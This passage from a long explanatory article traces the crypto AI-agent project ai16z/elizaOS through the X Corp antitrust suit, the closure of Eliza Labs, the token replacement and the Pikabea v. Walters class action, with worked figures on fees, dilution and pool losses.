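At the end of January, Walters announced that ai16z would become elizaOS. Chris Dixon, who runs Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, told Unchained that the firm had asked for the change because the name "was creating a little bit of confusion". Walters's announcement gave only the project's growth and the chance to work with established companies as reasons, and the project's spokesperson wouldn't say whether a16z's request had played a part. The project was growing, and Walters had just visited developers in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Seoul. But Dixon's account explains why it gave up a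 famous name three months after launch. Walters kept the AI16Z ticker for the time being and said there would be no new token, although one eventually replaced it.

The project's own records are most useful for finding out who did what. According to ElizaOS's *odilitime*, a machine-written profile, the developer Odilitime started contributing in November 2024 and soon became a main release manager, combining finished changes into new versions. The profile counts 159 changes by Odilitime and 613 reviews of other people's changes.

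The contributor known as jin worked more on documentation and the community. In March 2025, ElizaOS (2025) recorded jin leading work on pictures and flow charts for the software's instructions. Another summary by ElizaOS (2025) mentions jin's plan to pay community members for useful work after it was done. A task list from ElizaOS (2025) assigns jin to find safer ways to summarise chats and Odilitime to coordinate the token's economics. Neither the launch notes nor the reports by Blockworks, Unchained and Jaupi mention Sebastian Quinn-Watson, whose name also comes up in connection with Eliza Labs.

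By May 2025 Walters had about 20 people working every day. Walters told Wilser that a bot asked each employee for a daily update and summarised the team's chats. The Magick Plan had proposed much of this for the first Eliza.

### Agents and other people's money

The original pitch was an AI that would beat Andreessen at investing. According to *DCo Podcast*, Walters said in December 2024 that "AIs are going to invest all of the money". A few weeks later, Walters told Delphi that current language models were not suited to direct trading, because showing a model a series of prices and asking it when to buy wouldn't work. A model would be more useful for reading a busy group chat and listing who had recommended what.

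This fits the design of AI Marc better than the slogan did, since the trading skill was always supposed to come from the members. Walters also called a success rate of about 41% for AI trading systems "quite good", but the rate alone doesn't show whether a system is profitable. A trader who is right 41% of the time makes an average of 2.3% per trade if winning trades gain 20% and losing ones lose 10%, but loses an average of 1.8% if both are 10%.

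Walters preferred to give agents narrower financial jobs, such as managing a liquidity pool, a shared stock of two tokens that traders can swap between. The people who supply the tokens earn a fee on each swap. Walters said an agent could adjust the position automatically and let users invest "safely". That is too optimistic for volatile tokens. Suppose someone puts $100 of a new token and $100 of SOL into the simplest kind of pool, and the new token loses 90% of its value against SOL, whose dollar price stays the same. As traders sell the failing token into the pool and take out SOL, the supplier's share falls to about $63 before fees, compared with $110 if they had kept both tokens in a wallet. Walters was more careful in a warning to Decrypt about large sums, which gave the example of a desk that trades within fixed limits.

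Eliza Labs launched auto.fun on 17 April 2025, according to Solana Compass' *Auto.fun*. The site brought back the no-code approach Walters had given up after Magick. Ben Snyder, who led the site's go-to-market work, told Jaupi that users picked a template or started from scratch, described the agent's job in plain English and pressed a button to put it online. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Launch your own AI agent via Eliza Labs’ auto.fun* adds that the first agents would work on X and that financial services would follow.

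Each agent came with its own token, whose price rose by a formula as people bought it. To keep automated traders from buying up the cheapest tokens, auto.fun let a project acquire up to half of its own token supply before listing. The company called this "Fairer Than Fair", but an outsider might buy a token half owned by its makers. The makers also received part of the fee on every trade, so they could earn money from a heavily traded token even if nobody used the agent.

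One of the company's example prompts for an agent was to find investments paying at least 12% a year "and automatically allocate funds". High advertised returns in crypto usually come with high risks, and an agent following that instruction would have to ignore safer options that paid less. Neither Jaupi nor BlockchainGamer.biz mentions a limit on how much an agent could spend.

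## Lawsuits, closures and Walters's role in 2026: court papers and announcements

The first agents on auto.fun were meant to work on X, so Eliza Labs depended on access to the site. In June 2025, two months after auto.fun opened, X suspended the accounts of the company and Walters. On 27 August they sued X Corp in federal court in San Francisco.

### The suit against X

The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs as saying that X had pressed them for several weeks before the suspension to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month, and that they had declined. MLex (2025) quotes their claim that the licence was a "pretextual barrier" meant to keep small developers and open-source competitors off the site.

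The plaintiffs also accused X of copying. Walters said they had gone to X's headquarters to discuss working together, but that the company's tone later changed to "max extraction". Squiffs reports that, according to Walters, X wanted access to the framework, documentation and implementation details before it would restore the accounts. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the companion chatbot Ani, according to the suit "immediately" after X had obtained private knowledge of Eliza's code.

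That claim is hard to make about open-source software, because anyone can read the published code. It is stronger for things Eliza Labs hadn't published, such as its development plans, which Walters said they had shared with X. But the suit describes X questioning the company throughout June, July and August, and X couldn't have used anything it learned in August in a product released in July. X may have used what it heard earlier, but the order of events alone is weak evidence that it did.

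Eliza Labs also anticipated a defence under Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many claims over what they publish or remove. According to PYMNTS, the company argued that the suspension was a "calculated and cunning" attempt to undermine a competitor, and therefore not a publishing decision.

In October, X responded by asking to move the case to Texas, arguing that the site's terms of service required the plaintiffs to sue there (MLex, *X seeks transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas*, 2025). The California judge granted the transfer, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to override those terms (MLex, *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas*, 2025). The ruling did not address the copying claim.

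MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025) reported on 23 December that the two sides had agreed to drop all claims in the suit. Six days later, MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reported that the Texas court had dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again.

The accounts returned on 29 December too, according to ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025), and Walters hosted a live audio session with more than 5,000 listeners. X probably restored the accounts as part of the agreement, but neither side published the terms. When the accounts returned, Walters wrote "We almost died" in a post quoted by MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025).

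### Babylon, Hyperscape and the end of Eliza Labs

Eliza Labs still needed income. In February 2026 it reorganised into small teams with fixed budgets and a policy of ending unsuccessful projects quickly. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026), a machine-written summary of project activity, lists two of the products meant to bring in money. Babylon, the simulated social network with prediction markets, charged a 1% fee and had just opened to the first 5,000 people on its waiting list. A betting service for duels in Hyperscape, the game modelled on RuneScape, charged fees of 2% and 1%.

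Fees this small would cover Eliza Labs's staff costs only with a large volume of bets. If the company still had the 20 or so people it had in May 2025, at an average cost of $100,000 a year each, it would need $2 million a year to cover them. To bring in that much, Babylon would need $200 million of trades a year, or $40,000 from each of its first 5,000 users. Hyperscape, at a combined 3%, would need about $67 million in bets a year.

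The change also worried the framework's contributors. Walters's lalalune account had proposed version 2.0.0, a large rewrite supporting the programming languages Rust and Python as well as TypeScript. Contributors noticed the rewrite wasn't on the new list of priorities and asked whether it still mattered.

The same summary suggests that Eliza Labs's leaders rejected early acquisition offers, partly because they compared the company's value with the nearly $3 billion that the project's tokens had once been worth. The summary doesn't identify any bidder or price. If that was their reasoning, it was poor, because a buyer would have acquired a team, some products and very little revenue, while other people would still have owned most of the tokens.

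By 12 April Walters had announced that Eliza Labs was shutting down. ElizaOS (2026) attributes the closure to worsening market conditions, a treasury heading towards zero and missed revenue targets. Walters said Eliza would continue as an open-source community project and offered to help the staff who were losing their jobs. Odilitime, by then head of engineering, was willing to keep contributing in a personal capacity.

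The Eliza Foundation lasted a few months longer than the company. On 24 April Odilitime said the foundation still had funds and remained responsible for the token, according to ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026). Community members had also set up a steering group for marketing and governance. They were frustrated that the official accounts carried nothing about a new lawsuit, much of which concerned the token.

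### Six new tokens for each old one

In January 2025 Walters said there would be no new token. The project began replacing AI16Z with ELIZAOS on 7 November that year. AI16Z existed only on Solana, while ELIZAOS also works on Ethereum and two other blockchains. According to Bankless, for each old token destroyed, the holder received six new ones and another four went to a "Generative Treasury" that AI agents were supposed to manage.

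Odilitime gave the same split in February 2026 and described the four as funding (ElizaOS, 2026). The supply figures are consistent with that split. There were 1.1 billion AI16Z tokens, and ten new tokens for each makes 11 billion, the total reported by MEXC and in the later lawsuit.

Someone who held 1% of the old supply, or 11 million AI16Z, received 66 million ELIZAOS, which is 0.6% of the new supply of 11 billion. Their share fell because four of every ten new tokens went elsewhere. The tenfold increase in supply would not have reduced it by itself, since a holder who received ten new tokens for each old one would still have had 1%.

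The loss didn't have to show up at once, because tokens held in a treasury affect the market mainly when somebody spends them. MEXC reported a price of $0.0064 and a market capitalisation of $48 million at the end of December. If both figures come from the same moment, about 7.5 billion tokens were in circulation, and the holder's 66 million were 0.88% of them.

Some people fared worse because they never exchanged their tokens. The project determined eligibility from a snapshot, a record of who held AI16Z on a certain date. Its Discord summaries also mention a minimum holding period of 30 days. By April the exchange had closed, and late applicants could only join a waiting list with no guarantee. Thieves also took advantage of the confusion, and one user lost 100,000 AI16Z to a fraudulent site.

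### Pikabea v. Walters

In the new lawsuit, *Pikabea v. Walters* (case 1:26-cv-03238), Gorka Pikabea sued Walters, Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the ai16z DAO and up to 50 unnamed people in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Pikabea was a resident of Spain, and his lawyers were Burwick Law. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* is the fullest published account of the complaint.

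Reports disagree about when Burwick Law filed the lawsuit. Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, gives 16 April, ClaimDepot 20 April, Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* 21 April, and Le (2026), in *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement*, 22 April. The most likely date is 20 April, because Blockport says the suit covered purchases up to the day of filing and ClaimDepot says it covered purchases up to 20 April. Walters announced the closure of Eliza Labs before any of these dates, so the lawsuit can't have been the original cause.

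Pikabea wanted to sue on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since its launch, and the complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. Four of its six claims were for deceptive practices and false advertising under the consumer laws of New York and California. The other two were negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone relies on) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else).

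None of the six was securities fraud, so Pikabea did not have to prove that AI16Z was legally an investment like a share, or that Walters had meant to deceive anyone. But New York's courts apply the state's consumer law only to deception that happens there, which could have been a problem for a buyer in Spain.

The central allegation was that the defendants had advertised a fund run by an independent AI agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it. The complaint cited a 30 October 2024 report by the news site Protos that people were operating the agent. That report is weaker support than it seems, because the project's FAQ at the time described autonomous trading as a future feature. In December 2024, Walters told Bankless that AI Marc was already trading, a claim that would have been harder to defend if people were choosing or approving the trades. The agent's server records might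 have shown whether they were.

The complaint also described the website, documentation and GitHub pages as a façade of legitimacy. This was one of its weaker points, since the software was real and many people outside the company had worked on it, though working software doesn't prove that an AI was running the fund.

In November 2024, Walters said on X that ai16z would not create a new coin, but according to the complaint, work on one had already been under way for at least two weeks. A token called ELIZA came out on 19 November and passed a market capitalisation of $80 million within an hour. An older token called eliza, in lower case, lost about 87% of its value. The complaint said that a wallet linked to one of the project's partners had sold its holdings just before Walters's announcement, and called this evidence of insider trading.

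Finally, the complaint challenged the replacement of AI16Z. It gave the same 60/40 split as the project but described the 40% differently. It alleged that 15% of the new supply went to undisclosed private investors, 10% to the team and contributors, and the rest of the 40% to entities the defendants controlled. Bankless had described a treasury run by agents. Both descriptions could be partly true, because a treasury can pay investors and staff, but they differ on who decided where the tokens went.

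Dilution explains only a small part of buyers' losses, though. AI16Z had already lost 96% of its value before the replacement began, falling from more than $2.6 billion at its peak to about $100 million in August 2025. For people who bought at the peak, the allegation about the AI fund mattered far more than dilution.

### How the case ended

The case ended on 8 July 2026, less than three months after it began. The dismissal was with prejudice for Pikabea, who can't sue again over the same claims, and without prejudice for the proposed class, so other buyers can still sue within the legal time limits. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

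Walters wrote on X on 4 August that the claim "was ridiculous" but that the project didn't have the money to fight it. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that the project had settled by giving a group of holders the rest of its treasury and all other available funds.

It isn't clear who received how much. A settlement binding every buyer would have required a judge's approval and notice to the class, but a private settlement with a few people requires neither. As of 5 August, Castro had found no terms in public filings, and Burwick Law had made no statement. Other buyers still have the right to sue, but the foundation has no treasury left to pay them.

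Walters also denied having made money from the token. They said they once had "$25m in my wallet", could have sold it all and instead "ran it to 0". According to Le, Walters said they had never sold their AI16Z, had drawn a modest salary similar to the project's other engineers', and no longer held any tokens. Solana's public records could show that a particular wallet never sold, but checking Walters's claim would require a complete list of the wallets they controlled. As Castro points out, the complaint's insider-trading allegations were mainly about other people's wallets, so Walters's denial doesn't answer them.

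### What "dead" means for the token

In the same post, Walters declared the token dead and said the foundation was winding down. He said holders should expect no buybacks, no reduction in supply and no further support. ELIZAOS continued to trade on exchanges and reached a record low two days later.

Published figures for the remaining value differ by a factor of seven, almost certainly because they refer to two different tokens. Le gives ELIZAOS a market capitalisation of $2.15 million, while The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gives "about $305,000" for the "ai16z token". Some AI16Z remained in circulation after the exchange, and *AI Agent Wars* (2026), a trader's blog post from February, put its market capitalisation at $400,000. Odilitime confirmed that month that the two tokens had separate contracts and that AI16Z was worth much less.

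The larger figure is therefore the better one for people who made the exchange. One per cent of AI16Z was worth about $26 million at the peak. The 66 million ELIZAOS that replaced it were worth roughly $13,000 in August 2026 if all 11 billion tokens were in circulation, and somewhat more if fewer were.

Walters promised never to let a token near Eliza again. Le's version of the quotation ends with "maybe", but The Block's doesn't. Holders have some reason to care which version is right, because Walters's earlier promise of no new token lasted less than a year.

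### Who owns Eliza

Walters said they were starting over, "since I own the IP". Intellectual property (IP) covers several things that can have different owners. Copyright in code normally belongs to whoever wrote it, or to their employer if they wrote it as part of their job. Volunteers and Eliza Labs staff wrote much of Eliza's code. For Walters to own all of it personally, the company and many individual contributors would have had to sign over their rights, and he did not describe any such transfer.

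The claim is more plausible for the name, the web domains and the code that Walters wrote. In the spring, though, ElizaOS listed as unsettled whether the new steering group had a legal right to the project's domains.

Ownership makes little practical difference to developers who use Eliza, because the open-source licence on the code they already have holds whoever owns the copyright. It matters more to an investor, who would want to know that nobody else could claim the name. Walters has particular reason to care, having by their own account lost an earlier open-source project.

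### Walters's work since August 2026

A few hours before declaring the token dead, Walters wrote on X that the team was raising capital for the Eliza software. In another post that day, they said the Eliza team wanted to work with robotics, "physical AI" and hardware companies, and offered a Linux-based operating system built around agents that other companies could sell under their own brands. Castro could not establish whether the money was for a new company, or what would happen to the project's existing assets and code repositories.

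The project also opened eliza.army, a programme that pays contributors from a pool of $10,000 a month. It pays in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, so their pay doesn't depend on Eliza's success. The pool is small for software of this size. Split equally among the 32 contributors active in July 2025, it would give each about $312 a month.

Walters has said they may return to crypto when its culture matures, but for now they call the industry "absolute trash". They had begun to distance themselves from it before the settlement. In February they were posting about AI on X and keeping most of their crypto news for Farcaster, a smaller social network. They say they aim to keep working on agents for the next ten years, "going where the big corps won't go".

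In September 2026 Walters's profile read "Agentic Research @elizaOS", and the research had its own website under the name Eliza Research. The profile did not mention a fund, a token or the company that closed in April. Its wording fits someone who leads an open-source project and researches agents, which is still the best description of Walters's role as of December 2026.
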